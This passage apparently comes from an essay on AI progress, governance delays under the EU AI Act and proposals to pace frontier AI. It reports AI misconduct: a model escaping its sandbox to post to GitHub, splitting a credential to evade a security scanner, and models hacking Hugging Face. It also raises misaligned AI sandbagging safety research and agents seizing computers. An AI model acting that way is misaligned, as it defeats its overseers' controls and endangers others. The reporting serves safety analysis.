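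If Lifland and colleagues' estimate of a 1.7-times speedup is right, p in Amdahl's formula is higher than 26%, probably because Claude also helps with the research that people lead. With p at 26%, AI could make research at most 1.35 times faster, even if Claude's share took no time.

The 1.7 figure comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, which measured progress with the company's version of a general index of AI capabilities. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

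METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out. According to the ten-area forecast, AI will help most with these tasks. METR couldn't make a similar estimate for alignment research because the field has no accepted score, so a doubling of capability progress doesn't show how much alignment research has sped up.

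Pretraining researchers do have such a score, *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. It is equivalent to perplexity, which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calls key to understanding AI progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) gives the company's results going back to GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis of 13 models for METR, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

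AI may not have caused this acceleration, so it need not contradict the ten-area forecast, which ranked pretraining as the capability area that AI would speed up least. gw (2026) argued on the LessWrong page *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it fixed the problem around March 2026, it benefited all at once from two years of ordinary human research and a stock of unused computing power. If so, the rapid improvement should end when that backlog runs out, whereas it could continue or even accelerate if AI caused most of it.

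Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code, solve science problems and behave helpfully. Still, researchers can test a change to pretraining and see from one number whether it helped. An AI can run thousands of these tests without needing people to judge the results.

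### Safety work that a computer can check

Some safety work offers feedback at least as clear as capability work does. In *formal verification*, a programmer writes a mathematical proof that software has some property, and a small program called a proof checker checks every step. Until recently, writing these proofs was too slow for almost all software. The proof for seL4, an operating system core with 8,700 lines of code, was 200,000 lines long and took 20 person-years, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

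In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem reported that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) adds that during this work Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs are 180 million lines long (Tom Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), about 900 times the length of the seL4 proof.

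Length is a poor measure of a proof's value, though, and the two projects proved different things. The seL4 proof shows that the software meets its specification. Claude's proofs show that programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They cover 239 test programs, with inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, on a simplified model of a computer, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Even so, work once limited to specialists is now possible for ordinary software.

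Mathematics allows a closer comparison of people and AI on the same task. In 2024, mathematicians began a multiyear project to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude finished such a proof in 11 days. Claude wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems, largely on its own.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explained in advance why AI would be so useful for this kind of work. The proof checker rejects every invalid proof and the model has to try again, so it doesn't matter if the model writes nonsense. People don't hold up the work by having to read the proof, though they still have to check that the theorem means what they think it means.

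A programmer can state precisely what it means for a program not to crash, but nobody knows how to state precisely, in terms of a neural network's numbers, that an AI will do what its users intend. Formal verification can make the software around an AI harder to break into or escape from, which helps with control and security. But it can't yet prove that the AI itself is aligned, however easy proofs become to produce.

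### When people have to check the research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research: work that tries to improve a numerical score, ordinary science, which relies on experiments, and conceptual research, which relies on thinking a problem through. He expects AI to have the most trouble with conceptual research because it provides the poorest feedback. Alignment includes all three kinds. For example, researchers can score a method for finding jailbreaks, but they may argue for years about whether a theory of an AI's goals is right.

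Poor feedback slows automation in two ways. Developers have less to train on, since they can't reward a model for good research if they can't recognize it. People also have to spend more time checking the work. Suppose a study takes a person ten days and a colleague needs two days to check it. If AI does the study in one day, the total falls from 12 days to 3. If the check takes ten days instead of two, the total falls only from 20 days to 11.

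AI can take over some of the judgment as well. In an Anthropic experiment, Claude suggested what to do next at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web reported that Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. Better judgment helps safety research, which depends heavily on choosing what to investigate, but it helps capability research too. It also reduces the need for human checking only if people can trust the AI.

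A misaligned AI might deliberately do poor safety research or hide results that would lead its developers to change it. A proof checker rejects a bad proof whether the model made a mistake or cheated, but a person reading a long argument about alignment has no equivalent check. The more capable the AI is, the harder its mistakes may be to find.

The danger is greatest if AI systems also build their successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how rare problems could then accumulate from one generation to the next, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them" (quoted in The Decoder). Capability researchers face less of this risk, because they can usually measure whether the next model is more capable.

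The forecaster who scored the ten areas therefore recommended making more safety research measurable. For example, researchers can train a model to have a hidden flaw and then score detection methods by how often they find it. They can also have one AI attack a system while another defends it. An AI could improve its methods on such problems as quickly as it improves code. But a method that reliably finds planted flaws could still miss one that arose by itself during training, so people would have to work out whether the score predicts how well the method finds such flaws.

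## How standards and laws get made, and how late they run

Delays are easier to measure in governance than in alignment research, because laws and the standards that go with them have deadlines, while most alignment research has none. The best-documented case is the European Union's AI Act, which came into force on August 1, 2024, with its rules due to apply in stages over the next three years. On July 24, 2026, nine days before most of the rules for high-risk AI systems were due to apply, the EU published a second law that postponed them until December 2027.

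The planning fallacy explains only part of these delays. Even when nobody made a bad forecast, a law can be late because legislators disagree, an election changes who is in charge, or companies lobby for more time. A slip factor from past projects can correct for a planner's optimism, but it is a poor predictor of whether a government will still want the law in two years.

### From proposal to enforcement

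The AI Act has to pass through about seven steps before an official can fine a company for selling an unsafe high-risk system:

| Step | In the AI Act | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | April 2021 | Consultation and drafting |
| Negotiation | Until December 2023 | Disagreement among governments and members of parliament |
| Adoption | June 2024, in force that August | Votes, translation and publication |
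| Technical standards | Requested in May 2023, first one in effect in October 2026 | Drafting, public comment and consensus |
| Guidance | Some due as late as September 2027 | Drafting and consultation |
| Staffing | National authorities due in August 2025, some of them late | Budgets, national laws and hiring |
| Enforcement | From December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring | Complaints, investigations and appeals |

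Procedural rules set a minimum length for some of these steps, though legislators can often shorten it. The AI Act came into force 20 days after publication, while the law that postponed the high-risk rules did so after three, because its drafters declared the matter urgent. Public comment is harder to shorten, since people need time to read a draft and work out how it affects them.

Enforcement has waiting periods too. National authorities can ask the AI Office, the EU's central AI regulator, to act on a system that only the office may supervise. The office has up to four months to tell them whether it will act. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, AI time horizons would more than double in four months.

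The steps also depend on one another. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asked for technical standards while the Act was still a draft. That gave the standards bodies an early start, but the Commission had to revise its request to match the final text once legislators agreed on it.

In the United States, federal AI legislation hasn't got past negotiation in Congress. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Congress was at an impasse over AI in September 2026 and President Trump opposed federal legislation. Nobody has scheduled a law, so there is no planned date from which to calculate a slip factor, and the planning fallacy does little to explain the law's absence.

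### Standards due in 2025

The AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems. For example, developers must manage risks and make sure that people can oversee the system. Harmonised standards turn these requirements into technical specifications. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that follows an approved standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities presume it complies with the matching part of the law unless they prove otherwise. Companies may comply in other ways, but then they have to work out for themselves what the law requires of their product.

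The Commission requested the standards on May 22, 2023, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. It sent the request to CEN and CENELEC, two organizations that bring together Europe's national standards bodies. The request covered ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity, and the work was due by April 30, 2025.

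In September 2024, CEN and CENELEC told the European Commission about "significant delays". By April 2025, they expected to finish in 2026 (Kroet, 2025). That June, the Commission nevertheless set a new deadline of August 31, 2025, about ten weeks away. *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) also gave the two bodies two months to submit an updated work plan, which made the plan due about a week before the work itself.

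The people doing the work had already said they would miss this deadline, so an official date like this one isn't a forecast. Slip factors for governance therefore reflect both honest optimism and dates that officials chose for legal or political reasons. Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards on Substack, did forecast that the standards were unlikely to be adopted until 2026, and he was right about the first of them.

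That first standard covers quality management, meaning the procedures a company uses to develop, document and monitor its AI systems. Its draft went out for comment in October 2025, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives its adoption date as July 12, 2026 and its effective date as October 14. The slip factor from request to adoption is about 1.6 against the April 2025 deadline and 1.4 against the August one. Measured from the request to the effective date, it is 1.75 and 1.5.

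CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls the standard one of the first building blocks, with others to follow on risk management, cybersecurity and logging. The risk-management draft went out for comment in May 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). If it moves at the same pace as the first standard, CEN and CENELEC would adopt it around February 2027. It would then take effect around May, almost two years after the August 2025 deadline but about half a year before the postponed rules apply.

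### Why the standards were late

Smith listed several causes: the work was complex, the timetable was tight, and the standards bodies were short of resources. Some of the Act's requirements were also new, so the drafters couldn't borrow from existing international standards. Planners tend to underestimate difficulties like these. The Commission gave a similar reason for setting a new deadline, calling the subject "technically complex and novel".

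Another cause on the list was the need for agreement within one of the largest and most diverse committees in European standardization. Companies, academics and campaign groups all take part, which the standards bodies regard as one of the committee's strengths. This breadth slows agreement, but the EU has chosen to accept the delay because companies would otherwise have even more influence over the rules they will have to follow.

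In October 2025 the standards bodies decided to speed up the work, using measures that CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls exceptional and temporary. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the public comment stage went well, the bodies would publish without a final vote and leave any comments for the next version. They hoped to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

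So part of the original schedule was optional. Skipping the vote saves time, but a company may then have to follow a standard with problems that its drafters know about and haven't fixed. Anyone comparing two readiness dates should check whether they refer to standards of the same quality.

### How late standards postponed the law

The high-risk rules could have applied on August 2, 2026 without finished standards, because the standards are voluntary, but legislators decided that this would cost companies too much and postponed the rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, gives two main reasons for the postponement: standards and other guidance were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules.

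| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Slip factor from August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and law enforcement | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | 1.7 |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | 1.3 |

These slip factors are minimums, since legislators could move the dates again. They also depend on where the count starts. Counted from the Commission's proposal in April 2021, the rules for listed uses will take 79 months instead of the planned 63, a slip factor of only 1.25. The delay is 16 months either way. Applying a governance slip factor to another law therefore requires counting from the same step.

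This is an example of merge bias. The rules depended on standards, guidance and authorities, and legislators weren't willing to apply the rules while any of these was badly late. A law that was on time in 2024 was therefore delayed by work that legislators had left to others.

The Commission had first proposed that companies follow the high-risk rules only once the standards and other support tools were in place, according to the *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation. The proposal included a latest possible date, but until then each month of delay in the standards could have delayed the rules by a month. Companies whose experts help draft the standards would have had a reason to work slowly.

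The final law uses fixed dates instead, which removes that incentive. But if the standards are late again, legislators will have to choose between applying the rules without them and postponing the rules a second time. In 2026 they made that choice so late that companies preparing for the August deadline had little warning that they could stop. According to the law firm Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, the Council, which represents the member governments, gave its final approval on June 29, and the law came into force on July 27, six days before the old deadline.

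Some of the new supporting deadlines leave little room for delay. The Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance on how companies should monitor high-risk systems after selling them, three months before the first rules apply. Counting from July 2026, the guidance will come out after those rules apply if it takes more than about 1.2 times as long as planned. The quality-management standard took 1.6 times as long as first planned.

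Some high-risk systems won't have to meet the rules even after they start to apply in December 2027. A company that lawfully sold a system before then can usually keep selling the same model without meeting the rules, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Postponing the rules therefore also gives companies 16 more months to put exempt systems on the market.

### A late code that didn't delay the rules

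Most of the AI Act's high-risk rules cover how organizations use AI, for example in hiring. A separate part covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and has extra requirements for the most capable ones. This part matters more for the margin between dangerous capability and safeguards, because it applies to the companies most likely to build dangerous systems.

For these models, the Act called for a code of practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the legal requirements, by May 2, 2025. The final version appeared on July 10, 69 days late. The code's slip factor is about 1.25, counted from August 2024, when the Act came into force.

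The code's lateness didn't delay the rules for general-purpose models, which began to apply on August 2, 2025, as planned. Companies had 23 days before then to read the finished code, although they had seen earlier drafts. The Commission's power to fine them for breaking the rules began a year later, in August 2026, also on schedule.

The code was meant to do less than the standards, since it was for a few large developers and gave them no presumption of conformity. It was also only slightly late and was ready before the rules took effect. With one case of each kind, it is hard to tell which difference mattered, but the two cases suggest that a two-month delay in supporting work may have no effect on the law, while a year's delay can postpone it.

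### Deadlines that governments and companies met

Governments sometimes meet their deadlines. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 gave federal agencies long lists of tasks, each with a deadline. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) states that the agencies had completed every task due within 270 days on schedule, a slip factor of at most 1. This is the administration's account of its own work. Unlike the European standards, the tasks were short, and the agencies doing them answered to the president who had set the dates.

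President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* now lists it as defunct. Some of the agencies' work may have survived, but the order no longer requires anyone to continue it. A government can have a safeguard in use one year and abandon it the next, so a forecaster needs to ask how long it will last as well as when it will be ready.

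Companies have also agreed to deadlines. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A framework sets out which dangers a company will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had one. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs around the deadline. Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft by then and finished it in August 2025, and Mistral AI, a French developer, missed the deadline.

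The Seoul deadline was relatively easy to meet because each company could write its own framework without anyone else's agreement. The rush in February suggests that a fixed date helped, as it did for the students who had one week instead of two. But publishing a framework is an early step, and outsiders can't tell from its publication date whether the company follows it.

The dated cases so far give these slip factors:

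| Task | Counted from | Due | Outcome | Slip factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First AI Act standard | May 2023 | April 2025 | Adopted in July 2026 | 1.6 |
| High-risk rules for listed uses | August 2024 | August 2026 | Now due in December 2027 | At least 1.7 |
| High-risk rules for products | August 2024 | August 2027 | Now due in August 2028 | At least 1.3 |
| Code for general-purpose models | August 2024 | May 2025 | Published in July 2025 | 1.25 |
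| US agencies' 270-day tasks | October 2023 | July 2024 | On time | 1.0 at most |

The European figures are similar to the thesis students' 1.6, but four of the five rows come from a single law, and the first three are closely connected. The figures also don't cover laws that failed to pass. There is no comparable figure for alignment research, so nobody can say whether governance is slower.

### From an incident to an accord in ten weeks

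Governments can move much faster after a shock. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI technology, while the company was evaluating them (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Ten weeks later, on September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Several AI executives had also been calling for slower development, so the incident wasn't the only reason for the agreement.

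The companies promised to monitor what their models can do and how well aligned they are, and to give the staff responsible enough authority. They also promised outside audits and a board committee to review progress. The accord had no dates. On December 3 the companies and the White House agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

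- By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

If the companies meet these dates, they will have gone from a public incident to auditors and internal standards in just over six months. CEN and CENELEC took 38 months to adopt their first standard for the AI Act. The accord has so far produced only promises and a timetable, and its first deadline is still weeks away, so it has no slip factor yet.

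### Would meeting the deadlines make anyone ready?

Readiness requires safeguards that are in use, and most of the December promises concern earlier steps. A company can hire an auditor on December 31 who has not yet examined any of its models. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The roadmap due the same day will presumably contain later dates, which will matter more for judging readiness.

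The companies are also to hire auditors a month before they need to have minimum internal standards, so an auditor may at first have no agreed standard to audit against. The companies will write those standards themselves. That is much quicker than seeking consensus across Europe, but it leaves out most of the people whose objections slowed the European work, including some who may have been right.

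The accord also has no means of enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding", and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it "a start". An internal safety team can help only if managers listen to it. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff's concerns about the security of the company's models went unheeded months before the Hugging Face incident.

An earlier temporary agreement lasted longer than expected. In July 2023, leading AI companies promised the Biden administration to test their models for dangers such as biological and cyber risks, using their own staff and outsiders. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) states that the companies intended these promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. More than three years later, Congress still hasn't passed a comprehensive law, and Duball describes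 the new accord as another stopgap.

Voluntary promises can still lead to binding laws. Companies that have already hired auditors and written standards will find it easier to comply with a law that requires both. Legislators can also copy whatever works, but only if someone outside the companies can tell what works.

The obvious candidate in the US government is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the Commerce Department. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence. By the usual measures this step is complete, since the center exists and has staff, but the center may be less useful than that implies if political officials can influence its findings.

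Changes at the companies in 2027 would be a better measure of the accord. For example, auditors might gain access to models before release, or publish findings that a company would have preferred to keep private. A company delaying or altering a model because of an audit would be stronger evidence of readiness than six signed contracts.

### Too slow or too early?

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that governments are moving far too slowly. He writes that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought that even the latest policy efforts were at least a year behind the technology.

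A few weeks later, a UN panel similarly found that policymakers were struggling to keep up with AI and called for better safeguards, according to *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* (Moon, 2026). The AI Act is one example of this delay. The Commission proposed it 19 months before ChatGPT's release, and its rules for high-risk uses are now due to apply five years after that release.

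But Amodei also argues that a law can come too early. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic expected AI to become dangerous but didn't know exactly how the dangers would appear or how best to test for them. A detailed law written then might have made companies do a lot of pointless paperwork while missing the most serious risks. He calls this an instance of the Collingridge dilemma, in which people can't foresee a technology's effects until it has become hard to control.

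Anthropic therefore supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents, including one that California passed in 2025. Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules, including mandatory tests by outsiders and a government power to block dangerous models. He runs one of the companies they would cover, so he has an interest in what the rules require and when they start. But his argument about timing doesn't depend on that interest, and there is evidence for both parts of it.

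Some of that evidence is in the EU's 2026 law, which corrected the AI Act less than two years after it came into force:

- The original definition of a safety component was so unclear that it risked treating too many AI systems as high-risk. The new one leaves out systems that only assist users or make a service more efficient.
- The Act had required every organization that provides or uses AI systems to ensure that its staff understood AI. Legislators decided that this was unsuitable for many of them, especially small companies, and now require only that they support such learning.
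- The Act had no explicit ban on AI systems made to produce sexual images of real people without their consent. Apps that do this had since spread, so legislators added a ban, which began to apply on December 2, 2026.

The first two were too broad and the third was a gap, so the AI Act contained both of the mistakes that Amodei warned about. But all three were fairly easy to fix. The amending law took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, compared with 39 months for the original. It was faster partly because legislators had a deadline and many companies welcomed the extra time, and partly because legislators could amend a few articles instead of negotiating a whole law again.

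US House Speaker Mike Johnson has said that the recommendations of an earlier House task force on AI were "rendered obsolete" by advances in the technology, and that consensus had been elusive. Congress had studied AI early but passed no law it could later amend. It avoided locking in the wrong rules, but it also has much less to build on in its next attempt.

The table gives a rough idea of what starting in December 2026 would mean at each of the speeds seen so far.

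| Pace | Time taken | Finished if started in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, from proposal to rules for listed high-risk uses | 79 months, as now scheduled | July 2033 |
| AI Act, from proposal to coming into force | 39 months | March 2030 |
| EU's amending law, from proposal to coming into force | 8 months | August 2027 |
| White House accord, from incident to signing | 10 weeks | February 2027 |

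If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, a new law that took as long as the AI Act would come years too late, and only amendments and voluntary agreements could be ready in time. If AGI is ten years away, any of the four would be ready in time if work starts now.

### Would governments use a delay?

Whether work starts now depends partly on how dangerous AI already looks. Amodei recalls that it was hard to persuade policymakers to act while AI resembled an ordinary consumer product. By mid-2026 he found many of them more open to action, because the evidence of AI's power and risks had become undeniable. In this respect, governance resembles alignment research that has to wait for a capable model. When governance will be ready depends partly on when a convincing warning arrives and how long it takes to respond.

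Slower AI progress gives governments more time mainly for work they have already begun. If progress had been two years slower and the Hugging Face incident had happened in 2028, the companies would probably have signed their accord in 2028 too, and the time between that warning and any greater danger might have been no longer. But work with its own timetable, such as the European standards, could have used the extra two years.

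Legislators and standards bodies may also use the extra time to delay further. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI because the standards were late, and the standards bodies now have until December 2027 before being late would postpone anything again. If AGI forecasts also moved later, companies that wanted another extension would have a better argument for it, and legislators would find it easier to grant. Starting early helps only if legislators and standards bodies keep to their deadlines when the danger seems further off.

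## Making capability wait for safety

A company or government can also tie the two dates together, so that nobody has to forecast which will come first. Under a *conditional rule*, a developer may take a step up in capability only after someone has confirmed that the safeguards for that step work. The step then happens on the later of two dates:

Paced capability date = the later of the unpaced capability date and the readiness date

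As long as developers obey the rule, the margin can't be negative, because late safety work delays capability. The table applies the rule to an invented plan in which capability takes 6 years and safety takes 7.

| What happens | Capability without the rule | Safety ready | Capability under the rule | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both go as planned | Year 6 | Year 7 | Year 7 | 1 year |
| Both take twice as long | Year 12 | Year 14 | Year 14 | 2 years |
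| Only safety takes twice as long | Year 6 | Year 14 | Year 14 | 8 years |
| Only capability takes twice as long | Year 12 | Year 7 | Year 12 | None |

A fixed-length pause works differently, because somebody has to choose the length in advance. A one-year pause would be just enough in the first row, but would leave safety a year late in the second and seven years late in the third. The planning fallacy makes too short a pause likely, since people would probably base its length on an underestimate of how long the safety work will take.

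A conditional rule needs no such estimate, but when people agree to it, nobody knows how long it will delay capability. Suppose the durations of capability and safety work are independent and lognormal, with medians of 6 and 7 years respectively and a σ of 0.5 for both. The rule then delays capability in 59% of cases, and the average delay is 2.6 years, including cases with no delay. If the median for safety is 5 years instead, the average delay is still 1.2 years, because safety work sometimes finishes much later than capability work.

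The rule could also cause a deadlock. Some safety research requires studying a capable model, so a ban on training that model until the research is finished would block both the training and the research. Developers can avoid this by training the model and studying it under safeguards while delaying wider use, unless training itself is too dangerous.

### How OpenAI held back a model

OpenAI did something like this in 2026 with a model trained to work on its own for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes how the company gave some staff access, saw behavior its tests had missed, and paused access until it had better safeguards.

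In one case, researchers asked the model to work on a public benchmark, which involved improving the training of a small language model, and to post its results only on Slack. The benchmark's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to keep it off the internet, then got out and posted its results on GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

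In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from using a login credential. The model split the credential into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them while its program ran. Each step could look acceptable alone, so OpenAI built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can stop the session to alert the user. It also wrote new tests based on the incidents, gave users a better view of what the model was doing, and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks.

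OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

This is a conditional rule working on a small scale. The delay was short because OpenAI could see what had gone wrong and already knew roughly how to fix it. But OpenAI chose the test, ran it and decided the result was good enough, and the result applied only to limited use of one model. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company paused its most advanced training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox.

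OpenAI paused training again in September, after learning that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. According to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, the company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again. This makes further training conditional on safeguards, although OpenAI decides when it is confident in them.

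### Promises that came due

AI researchers proposed rules like this before models were so capable. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* suggested that a developer stop certain work whenever a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would stop related work too, and all of them would resume only after adequate precautions were in place.

That September, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as the first policy of its kind. In it, the company sorted models into safety levels and promised to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind.

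Companies later loosened some of these promises. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4 under the third of its safety levels, Anthropic narrowed that level's security requirements so that they no longer included protection against some insiders with access to its systems. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise to stop on its own, arguing that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while others continued.

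Anthropic may have had good reasons for the May 2025 change, since a requirement written two years ahead can turn out to be unrealistic. But the planning fallacy predicts that plans will be unrealistic in this way. A company whose safeguards are late can delay its model or lower its standard, and the formula for the paced date assumes that it always delays.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

*Pacing* means slowing capability development so that safety work can keep up. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.

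Dario Amodei took up the idea in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had rejected a pause in 2023 because alignment researchers could learn too little from the models of the time. He gave three reasons for changing his mind. Researchers now had better models to study. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models worried him, even though it did little damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of AI agents could use a network of hijacked computers to take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

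He was careful to say that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. He wants companies to take the time they need to align and safeguard their models, with outsiders confirming that they have done so. He proposed three steps, not necessarily in this order:

1. Each leading AI company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Banks already have government supervisors working alongside their staff in a similar way.
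2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that everyone complies.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately, without waiting for its competitors.

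Amodei believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is partly a forecast of how fast safety research will go, so it needs the same correction as any other plan. If researchers expect to need two years and their slip factor is 1.6, like the thesis students', they will need 3.2 years, and a fixed two-year slowdown would end before they finished.

### Five principles for a law

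In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation:

- **Risk assessments.** Companies assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
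- **Embedded evaluators.** The first of the September steps becomes a legal requirement.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** For perhaps 60 to 90 days after finishing a significantly more capable model, a company may not use it to improve future models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait.
- **Pacing the frontier.** An agency can stop companies from training or deploying models beyond certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match.

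The last principle is a conditional rule, and the power to block models would help enforce it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, considers this combination close to a "license to train" and the essay's most far-reaching idea. He reports that Amodei had also considered limiting computing power for capability research, but now prefers thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer.

A company held at a threshold can resume capability work sooner by finishing its safety work sooner, an incentive that a company under a fixed limit doesn't have. But the company at the threshold also has an incentive to persuade the agency that unfinished work is finished.

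### What fourteen days buys

Anthropic has begun to follow some of these principles voluntarily. It has started working with embedded evaluators, and it will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). During the delay, it moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

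Only the pretraining delay depends even partly on safety progress. Anthropic says it will extend that delay if safety and security haven't improved enough by January. The 14-day wait ends on schedule regardless of progress on safety.

This table gives forecasters' estimates of how much time each measure would gain. The figures are medians or rough central estimates, and most come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they are not independent.

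| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks until a superhuman AI researcher, about 4 until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60-to-90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively |
| Cap of 15% on the computing power used for capability research | About a year until AI progress runs away |

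The estimates for the first three measures are from Lifland, who thinks the first estimate is slightly too low. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose the cap in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* and would move the rest of the computing power to customers and safety research.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's current proposals would not provide the extra year or two he hopes for.

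Still, a short delay can be useful for work like fixing security flaws, which are numerous, can be fixed in parallel, and are easy for everyone to confirm as fixed. A six-week delay would make almost no difference to a theory that takes 25 years to develop.

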